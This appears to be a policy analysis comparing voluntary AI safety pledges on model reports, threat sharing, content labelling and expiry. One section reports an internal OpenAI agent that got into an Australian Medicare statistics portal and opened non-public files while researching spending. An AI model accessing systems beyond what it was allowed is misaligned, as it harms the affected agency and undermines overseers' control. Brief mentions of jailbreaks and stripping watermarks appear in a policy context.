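Almost everything outsiders know about a company's tests, thresholds and security comes from the company's own documents. The pledges include clauses on what developers should publish and separate clauses on what they should tell governments and other developers. The publishing clauses are stronger.

### What developers publish, and when

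In the sixth White House commitment, companies promise reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each company decides whether a release is significant. Models that only its own staff use aren't public releases, so they need no report, and the scope limit excludes still more models.

The White House text sets no deadline for companies to publish their reports. In it, companies acknowledge that users should understand the systems they use, which requires the report to be out by launch. But a company that published its report six months late would still have complied with the wording.

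The reports "should" cover four subjects: safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people ought to use the model, effects on areas such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). On the obligation scale, publishing the reports scores 3 and covering these subjects scores 2, so a company could publish a thin report without breaking a promise. It has less freedom to leave out its methods, because the first commitment includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports.

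In the third action of its code, the G7 advises developers to publish reports with "meaningful information" about all new significant releases. The text does not include the word "public" before "releases", so the advice also covers models sold only to a few chosen customers. Developers should keep the reports up to date and make them clear enough for users to interpret the system's output. Under the fifth action, organisations should disclose their risk management policies, which is the closest any of the earlier instruments came to asking for a safety framework.

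The UK government's Bletchley statement mentions "transparency" as one part of safety testing, without asking anyone to publish anything.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but the commitments don't specify in detail what the reports must contain or require one for each model. The companies' main duty was to publish a safety framework. A framework shows the level of risk at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model, but not how close its latest model is to that level.

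Paragraph VII in AGORA's copy partly fills this gap. Companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, which include assessing each frontier model and monitoring how close it is to a threshold. This could mean they have promised the public some account of every assessment. The promise may also cover models still in training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* quotes paragraph VII alongside paragraph I's promise to assess risks during training where appropriate, and a company could hardly be open about those assessments if it disclosed nothing until launch. But "public transparency" could also mean just a yearly summary of procedures.

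| | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A report on each covered release; safety procedures | A report on each significant release; risk policies | Nothing specific | A safety framework; models' capabilities and limitations; how they carry out paragraphs I to VI |
| When | No date | No date, but reports stay up to date | – | Framework by February 2025; no date for the rest |
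| What they may withhold | Dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish | Intellectual property, under action 4 | – | Information that would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value |
| Reporting on models | 3, promised | 2, encouraged | 1, mentioned | 3, promised |
| Publishing a risk policy | 3, for safety procedures only | 2, encouraged | 0, absent | 4, promised with a deadline |

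### What they may hold back

Suppose a company finds that its model can guide a beginner past a difficult step in growing a dangerous pathogen. The company could disclose that it ran the test, whether the model crossed the company's threshold, and what answers the model gave. Publishing the answers would help an attacker. Disclosing that it ran the test would tell an attacker almost nothing, and disclosing the threshold result would tell them little more than which model is worth attacking.

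The White House exception covers results on dangerous capabilities, which the report should include only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A careful company would publish its findings without the test answers, but a less careful one could leave out both. Its readers would then learn from the section on procedures that it tests for pathogen-related capabilities, but not what it found.

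The Seoul exception is wider because it also protects "sensitive commercial information". A failed safety test can be commercially sensitive, since customers may leave when they hear about it. Companies may withhold such information only if publishing it would do damage "disproportionate to the societal benefit", which should favour disclosing a serious failure. But each company weighs its own losses against the benefit to everyone else, and outsiders can't check its decision because they don't see the withheld material.

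Under the Seoul text, companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The White House text has no such fallback. If companies followed this advice, someone outside would at least see the full result, which could make the Seoul arrangement better for the pathogen example. But "should" only recommends sharing, so a company that told nobody could argue that it had kept its commitment.

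### A system card, part by part

A developer's system card describes what a model can do and how the company tested it. Anthropic's description of its cards, updated in July 2026, lists the parts in the first six rows below. The last two rows come from its separate risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The Bletchley testing pledge has no column because it calls for none of these parts.

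| Part | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and benchmark scores | Commitment 6 | Action 3 | Introduction |
| Known limitations | Commitment 6 | Action 3 | Introduction |
| Potential risks | Commitment 6, for societal risks | Action 3 | Paragraph VII, through I |
| Results of safety evaluations | Commitment 6 | Action 3 | Paragraph VII, through I and II |
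| Results of red-teaming | Commitment 6 | Action 3 | – |
| How the company trained the model | – | Action 11, as one option | – |
| Threat models and safeguards | Commitment 1, for safety procedures | Action 5 | Paragraph VII, through I and III |
| Overall risk, and whether to continue | – | – | Paragraph VII, through II and IV |

The card matches the White House and Hiroshima lists most closely, while the risk report corresponds almost entirely to the Seoul commitments. The Seoul companies promised to carry out red-teaming but not to publish the results. Information about training has the weakest basis in the commitments. None of the four texts lists it among the contents of a model report, although the G7 mentions transparency as one possible measure for managing training data, and the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire includes a question about data sources.

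Anthropic links its public reports to the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It doesn't link them to the White House commitments, although the sixth of those describes a system card better than anything in the Seoul text. Not every publication can be credited to a pledge, because some now have a legal purpose. For example, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and other rules.

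In its Hiroshima report of April 2025, Anthropic said it published a card or an addendum "with each model release". By July 2026 the phrase was "with each new model family release". The difference may only be loose wording, but the newer version, taken literally, would allow a major upgrade within a family to appear without a card, whereas the White House promise covers every significant release in scope.

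### Sharing threats with governments and rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives, usually to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a particular event, and usually a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage.

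The White House text covers only information sharing. In the heading of the second commitment, companies agree to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. These attempts include jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Below the heading, the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop shared standards and best practices. Threats come up only in the next sentence, where the forum "can facilitate" sharing information about them. A company could therefore join a forum, share nothing about jailbreaks, and still keep the only concrete promise in the clause.

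The companies that signed the Seoul commitments kept only the promise to "work toward information sharing", which didn't even require them to join a forum. The Bletchley plans are for governments to share test results with one another.

Only the G7 included incidents. Its fourth action covers the "reporting of incidents" among developers, governments, civil society and academics, and its second encourages companies to keep records of incidents that people report to them. The fourth action combines sharing and reporting, which the Forum warns against. It gives the same loose advice for an urgent break-in as for a research finding that can wait.

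| | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum | 3, promised | 2, encouraged | 0, absent | 0, absent |
| Working toward sharing | 3, promised | 2, encouraged | 0, for developers | 3, promised |
| Attempts to get round safeguards | Named | Named | – | – |
| Reporting incidents | 0, absent | 2, encouraged | 0, absent | 0, absent |
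| Time limit | None | None | None | None |

The G7's Hiroshima code advises sharing information on "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In documents of that period, an "AI actor" is a person or organisation with a role in building or using AI. The White House used the term that way in the sentence on responsibilities that it added in September 2023. The drafters of the code were thinking mainly of people who attack models, though a reader in 2026 could easily take the phrase to cover software agents that escape their restrictions.

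### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members took twenty months from its launch to agree on how to share threats. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind them;
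- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. A company that hears about a jailbreak from a rival can use the information to strengthen its own defences, but not to advertise the rival's weakness. The Forum also had to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. This may explain part of the delay.

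In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either research or an attack. This goes further than the White House text requires. But the Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the six companies contribute equally or how quickly a warning reaches the others.

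The Forum also announced that it would test sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this expansion. Fourteen of the twenty Seoul companies were then outside the agreement, including Mistral, xAI and all three Chinese signatories, though all fourteen had promised to work toward information sharing. Attackers can take a technique that the six companies have learned to block and try it on a developer that never received the warning.

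Sharing with governments is further behind. The White House heading mentions "companies and governments" together, but nearly three years later the Forum described sharing with government partners as something to "explore". Developers also talk to governments outside the Forum's agreement, for instance when they submit models for testing, but they may warn one government when a different one needs the information.

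The OECD has a common format for reporting AI incidents, which would let officials compare incidents across companies and countries if everyone used it. But the pledges leave open who has to file a report, with whom and how soon, and a format can't settle that. One question in Anthropic's Hiroshima report, for example, was whether the company shares incident information with others and reports it publicly. Anthropic referred readers to its website and to the Forum's confidential agreement, and gave no direct answer about public reports.

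### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it opened files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

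The timeline below uses Australian dates and draws on emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
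| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 92 |

Some reports put the delay before notice at 84 days because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

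OpenAI had taken part in all four processes, but none of the texts required it to notify Australia.

The White House promise to publish reports covers public releases, and this agent was internal. The forum clause doesn't require companies to warn anyone about an event. The promise to reward people who report flaws covers flaws in the company's own systems, so it doesn't apply when a company's model finds a flaw in someone else's.

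The Hiroshima code comes closest. Under its fourth action, organisations should share information on security risks with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and the agency that runs the portal is surely relevant. But this is advice and sets no time limit, so OpenAI could argue that an email on day 83 followed it.

Paragraph VII of the Seoul text might cover the incident, which arguably bears on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But the text would have directed OpenAI to its home government, the United States, which was the wrong one. Australia could qualify only as another "trusted actor", at OpenAI's discretion, even though it had joined both the Bletchley session and the Seoul Declaration.

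According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. The company found the activity while reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Forum had made a related argument four months before the email, recommending reporting timelines that allow for thorough analysis because tight ones can produce unreliable reports.

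That is a fair objection to a rule that demands a full explanation within days, but a much weaker one to a rule that demands a short first notice. The notice needs only the name of the affected system, the date and a contact, and the analysis can follow. If OpenAI had promised to send such a notice within three days of finding an intrusion, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

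Only closer monitoring of the agent or better detection by the agency itself could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's staff recorded the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until then. Albanese said that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

The definition of an incident would matter as much as the deadline. The Forum wants reporting rules to have precise definitions with concrete thresholds, so that officials aren't overwhelmed by trivial reports. By OpenAI's account, this case would fall below a threshold based on the loss of personal data. It would clearly meet one based on unauthorised access to someone else's system, and the agency would then have learned of a weakness that other intruders could have used.

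The notice also needs to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. A workable clause would have each government name a contact for such warnings, and each company write to the contact in the country where the affected system is, wherever the company is based.

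## Labelling AI-generated content

Labelling clauses are meant to let an ordinary viewer find out whether AI made a particular piece of content, such as a picture or recording. They differ from system cards and incident notices, which describe a model or an event.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. An image generator that follows the standard writes a record naming the tool and adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the record and the picture with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record without signing the change.

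The signature on these records shows whether they have been altered, but it can't stop anyone from deleting a whole record, and a file without one looks like any other file. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, therefore goes too far in calling them "tamperproof". A screenshot captures only the pixels, and a website that compresses uploads may discard the record by accident. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote in 2024 that C2PA marking was "trivially easy to remove in seconds".

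A watermark is a pattern of changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. It survives a screenshot because it is part of the image. Heavy compression, cropping, added noise or a pass through another AI model can weaken it until the detector misses it. The viewer needs the right detector, since one company's tool can't normally read another's watermark.

Text is harder to watermark. In one common design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half for each new word, and the model picks words from the favoured half more often. Ordinary writing uses favoured words about half the time. Suppose a watermarked passage of 200 words contains 130 of them. Fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary passages of that length would have as many. If someone rewrites half the passage, the count falls to about 115, and roughly 2% of ordinary passages would have at least that many. The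 same proportion in a 20-word message is 13 favoured words, which is very weak evidence of a watermark because about 13% of ordinary messages would have at least as many.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), evaluates a third method alongside these two, fingerprinting. The company stores a short mathematical summary of each output and checks suspect files against its list. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, because the company stores it separately, but the method works only while the company keeps the list and answers queries. None of the pledges mentions fingerprinting by name.

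### The clauses side by side

In the fifth White House commitment, companies agreed to develop "robust" ways to mark AI-generated audio and visual content, using provenance data, watermarks or both, and to build tools that check whether a piece of content came from their own system. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The commitment doesn't mention text, so it doesn't ask companies to mark a fabricated news article.

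Three limits narrow the promise further:

- It leaves out content that people can easily tell from reality, or easily recognise as the company's own AI, such as an assistant's default voice. A cartoon needs no mark, but a convincing clone of a politician's voice does.
- The scope limit applies. An image generator slightly weaker than the industry's best is outside the July 2023 wording, although its pictures might fool just as many people.
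- It covers only public systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. The text sets no date for developing one, so a slow company could launch several image generators in the meantime without marking their output.

The G7 copied the sentence about identifying the model and not the user almost word for word. But the seventh action of its code refers to "AI-generated content" in general, which includes text. The code asks developers to mark content "where technically feasible", and marking a 20-word message arguably isn't feasible. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the code's tenth action asks developers to help write international standards for watermarking.

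In AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, companies promise "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". They don't specify a technique or promise a tool for checking whether content is AI-generated. The text covers only general-purpose models, so it probably applies to a chatbot that can generate images but not to a program that only generates images. The Bletchley testing pledge doesn't mention labelling.

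Technology companies signed AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. It covers convincing fake audio, video and images that depict candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. It excludes research models and models mainly for business customers. Signatories promised to work toward attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic content that users make with their models.

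The accord mainly added coverage of distribution. Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories. Ten of them had made the White House commitments, but TikTok, Snap, X and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are on none of the core lists. Platforms promised to seek to detect deceptive election content and to seek to "appropriately address" it. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* reported that they did not promise to ban or remove it. A platform could meet its commitment by publishing a policy. All eight commitments ran only "through 2024".

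| | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | Munich accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic audio and visual | Any, including text | Audio and visual | Realistic audio, video and images |
| Technique | Provenance data, watermarks or both | Watermarks "or other techniques" | None named | Watermarks or signed metadata, as examples |
| Tool for checking | Promised | Developers should try to build one | None | None for the public; platforms try to detect |
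| Duties for platforms | None | None | None | Detect and address, through 2024 |
| Grade for marking content | 3, promised | 2, encouraged | 3, promised | 3, promised |

### Why agreement came easily

The pledges probably agree more in substance on labelling than on any other subject. Only three of the four core instruments cover it, but their clauses share a purpose and, except for Seoul's, the same techniques. The companies' rivalries over open release and thresholds didn't prevent this agreement.

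This promise is easy for companies to keep, since they can attach a record of a picture's origin without delaying a model, showing it to a government or revealing how they trained it. Labels are also visible, so a politician worried about a fake video can point to one more easily than to a safety framework.

Much of the work was already under way. Adobe had helped to found C2PA well before the White House list. A week before the Munich accord, Meta, OpenAI and Google had announced plans to label AI-generated content using C2PA's standards, according to Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*. So the accord partly restated existing plans, as the Seoul promise on safety frameworks did.

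Meta's record is good evidence that companies find labelling less burdensome than other duties. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models and argued that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. A year later it signed the EU's separate code on labelling.

### Do labels reach viewers?

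Companies have built mechanisms for labelling AI-generated content. In Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center, which was reviewing the commitments, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company's image and video generators both add invisible watermarks. She mentioned C2PA metadata only for the image generator, but the clause accepts either technique. Google told the Brennan Center that it had extended its SynthID watermark from images and audio to text and video from its Gemini app. It called these technical solutions "still nascent and case-specific".

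Anthropic has much less to do under the White House clause, which does not cover text and exempts recognisable assistant voices. In July 2026 its Claude models produced only text and synthetic speech, and the company reported that it was following developments in watermarking and preparing to comply with the law. It could keep its promise while doing little more than that.

A label reaches a viewer only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays a notice. The developer is responsible for only the first step, so the 92% score for provenance in Wang and colleagues' assessment is weak evidence that viewers see labels.

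Two tests in 2025 followed AI-generated content from the generator to the platforms. In one, The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches provenance data called Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, and only in the description, where few people would look. One video can't establish a failure rate, but this one reached the platforms with its provenance data intact, so OpenAI had done its part.

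Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test with 516 posts of AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. The testers chose the posts, so the figure doesn't describe all AI-generated content on those sites. It also doesn't show which step in the labelling process failed, because three steps that each worked two times in three would also give about 30%.

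Both tests took place before the European marking duty applied, and a repeat might well go better. But at the rate found in the tests, labels could mislead people who trust them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of those, or 120. Of the 880 unlabelled pictures, 280 (32%) are still AI-generated. A missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 40% to 32%, but a viewer who has learned to look for labels may take it as a sign that the picture is real.

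The Munich signatories accepted that no combination of techniques could "fully mitigate" the risk. People who want to deceive can also choose a tool that adds no mark. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, raised this objection to a draft of the EU labelling code, which it said motivated disinformation actors "face zero friction" from. It proposed that developers who publish a base model build the marking in during training, that people who adapt the model preserve it where they can, and that sites hosting models keep or add it. Building the mark into the model is more promising than adding it with separate software, which the user of a downloaded model can switch off.

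### What the law has taken over

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes labelling a legal duty. Providers, the companies that supply generative systems, must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

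| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies, including the marking duty for systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty applies to systems already on the market before 2 August |

The later date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July. The delay affects only the marking duty, so the rules on deepfakes had no grace period, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Images, audio and video generated before 2 August need no label, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Whether text on matters of public interest needs one depends on when it was published.

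The European Commission's voluntary code accompanies the law and is much more specific than any of the earlier pledges. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026) reports that the drafters found no single marking technique good enough, so signatories must combine at least two where necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists the two as signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks. Either one was enough under the White House clause. If, for example, metadata survived an upload 20% of the time and a watermark 80%, and the two failed independently, at least one would survive 84% of the time. That is a small gain over the watermark alone, but metadata that survives carries a fuller history of the content.

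Signatories must also offer tools for detecting their content and keep existing marks on material that users feed into their systems. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories' terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. This gives companies grounds to close the accounts of users who do so, though it won't stop a determined forger.

By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code, 103 of them to the section for providers. Of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed that section, while Amazon and Inflection had not. Providers that haven't signed are still bound by the law and have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate. The Commission said in its July opinion on the code that signing isn't conclusive proof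 of compliance.

Article 50 covers text, which the White House clause did not, and it sets a compliance date and penalties. It applies however capable the model is, so it covers image generators that were too weak to fall under the July 2023 wording. It keeps part of the exemption for obviously artificial content. Deployers needn't label an AI-generated cartoon, because a deepfake must falsely appear authentic, but the provider still has to mark it.

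California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the original promise. It passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that names the company and the system, let users add a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. The companies that signed the White House commitments had promised a checking tool in 2023, but did not say when it would be available or whether it would be free.

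Neither Article 50 nor the original California act covers platforms that drop the mark. A site that only hosts someone else's video has no labelling duty under Article 50, which applies to providers and deployers. From 1 January 2027, California's 2025 amendment will require large platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and let users see it, and will bar them from knowingly stripping it out.

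## Monitoring, review and expiry

Labelling is the clearest case of binding law now covering the subject of a pledge. Both editions of the White House commitments provide for this, stating that companies "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". None of the other three core instruments has an end date. The four also differ in who checks the companies, what companies are due to deliver and how the text can change.

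| Question | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Nobody | The OECD collects reports but doesn't verify them | Nobody | Nobody |
| What is due, and when? | Nothing with a date | A yearly report from organisations that choose to take part | Nothing from companies | A safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France |
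| How can it change? | No procedure, though the administration issued a second edition | The G7 reviews it "as necessary", with consultation | No procedure | No procedure for the text; companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |
| When does it end? | When regulations cover "substantially the same issues" | No date; it applies while governments develop more lasting rules | No provision | No provision |

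AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments sets no deadlines after the summit in France. Companies promised to review their internal governance "continuously" but gave no date for reporting on it. No official body was responsible for checking which companies had met the summit deadline, so METR did it. The only change logged on the UK government's page is the addition of companies. Under paragraph VIII, outside checks on whether a company follows its own framework are also optional.

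### How the OECD reporting framework works

The G7 governments were the only brokers that promised monitoring. In the introduction to their code, they committed to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" and to consult the OECD. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 39 questions in the first version of the questionnaire, in seven sections that run from risk identification to benefits for society. Most ask for an explanation, and one asks how often the organisation reviews its security measures. To report, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. That probably excludes the three Chinese companies that accepted the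 Seoul commitments.

The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* require organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD's staff then check three things:

- whether the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- whether it has answered every question;
- whether its links and other supporting materials open.

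The three checks do not test whether the answers are true. A company could report that outside experts test every model before launch, then skip the test for one model, and its report would still pass. Under the pilot rules, the OECD could remove the company from its public list of participants for not doing what it reported, but a journalist, a rival or an employee would first have to expose the gap. Organisations on the list must also commit to the Hiroshima code, so being listed is better evidence that a company has accepted the code than a report alone.

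Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Companies told them that filling in the questionnaire had internal benefits. The reports were hard for outsiders to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and thirteen described company-wide practices, while ten also gave details of specific models. The researchers recommend stronger verification. Some participants may resist going further, since companies interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

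### Who has reported

According to the OECD's table, 24 organisations reported in 2025, counting TELUS and its subsidiary as one, and 16 of them reported again in 2026. The other eight include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. By 19 November 2026, all eight had gone more than a year without reporting, which is a ground for removal under the pilot rules. Their old reports are still in the table, which records submissions and is not the list of participants.

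Nineteen organisations reported for the first time in 2026. Ten are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Of the nineteen, only Cohere is on the White House or Seoul lists. The French share is probably high because the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency.

At that launch in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report in the table. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. The missing reports may still come, because the pledge had no deadline beyond a request to submit by 1 September for inclusion in the next review. The OECD also published 31 reports on one day in October, so it could have others it has not yet published.

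Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, and it takes account of AI agents. It should make reports easier to write and perhaps to compare, but none of the announced changes concerns verification, so readers will still have to take the answers on trust.

### Have the White House commitments expired?

Two sets of binding rules that could have triggered the White House expiry clause were in force by the end of 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious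 incidents and secure them. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary, so of the two EU measures only the Act could count as a regulation.

The comparison below uses the text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the White House's September edition.

| White House commitment | Does SB 53 cover the same issue? | Does the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
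| 1. Red-teaming | Partly: assessments of catastrophic risk, but not bias | Largely, for models with systemic risk |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly: incident reports to the state, nothing between companies | Partly: incident reports to regulators, nothing between companies |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | No | No |
| 5. Labelling AI content | No, though another Californian law does | Yes, in Article 50 |
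| 6. Public reports on models | Partly: uses, restrictions and catastrophic risk, but not fairness | Partly: mostly documents for regulators and other developers |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No | No |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | No | No |

The third commitment is the best match, because SB 53 also covers "unreleased model weights". But the expiry clause depends on whether a law covers the same issues, however strong its duties are. The White House text names specific safeguards, while SB 53 lets companies choose their own practices, so a less specific law could end a more specific promise.

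The first commitment has the opposite problem. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident that involves weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model that evades control. A model that systematically rejects qualified job applicants from one ethnic group would not meet this definition. If the law nevertheless counts as covering "substantially" the same issue as red-teaming, the promise to test for bias ends without a replacement.

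### For whom a promise would lapse

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose systemic risk. The companies in this table are invented.

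| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under the AI Act, if it sells the model in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $10 billion | All, including a framework | Systemic-risk duties |
| B | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $100 million | A basic report on each model, and incident reports | Systemic-risk duties |
| C | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $10 billion | None | Systemic-risk duties |
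| D | $10^{24}$ | $10 billion | None | Basic duties for general-purpose models |

If SB 53 can end the commitment on weights, it has done so for company A only. The AI Act could end it for A, B and C, but only if a European law can end a promise made to the US government, and perhaps only for models those companies sell in Europe. Company D would still be bound. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't easily sort the sixteen real signatories into these groups.

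The answer also depends on which government's regulations count, whether the eight commitments end together or one at a time, and whether they can end for some companies and not others. The White House left all three questions open.

| Reading of the clause | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only federal regulations count | All eight commitments remain in effect for all sixteen companies |
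| Any government's regulations count, but they must cover the whole list | All eight remain in effect, because neither law covers 4, 7 or 8 |
| Any government's regulations count, one commitment and one company at a time | SB 53 has ended commitment 3 for its largest developers, and arguably 1 and 6; the AI Act has arguably ended 1, 3 and 5 for companies it covers |

The first reading fits the circumstances best, because companies made the promises to a federal administration that wanted federal legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The second reading also has support, because the phrase "these voluntary commitments" suggests a single package. But the clause doesn't rule out the third reading, which a company would prefer if it wanted to drop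 a promise.

The phrase "come into force" is also ambiguous. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until a year later. Read literally, the clause could have ended a commitment a year before companies had to follow the rules replacing it.

Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have ended any commitment by the end of 2026. Illinois' SB 315 could do so only if it were in force and one state's rules were enough to end a commitment.

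The clause doesn't name anyone to settle these questions, and a company that decided a promise had lapsed would not have to announce it. A workable expiry clause would name the jurisdiction, list the commitments that each law replaces, and require companies to give notice before they stop following a commitment.

### The change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House commitments did not depend on that order. Companies had made them three months before Biden signed it, and they are not publicly known to have been withdrawn. Archiving the web pages did not withdraw them, and neither did Anthropic's failure to link its practices to the 2023 list.

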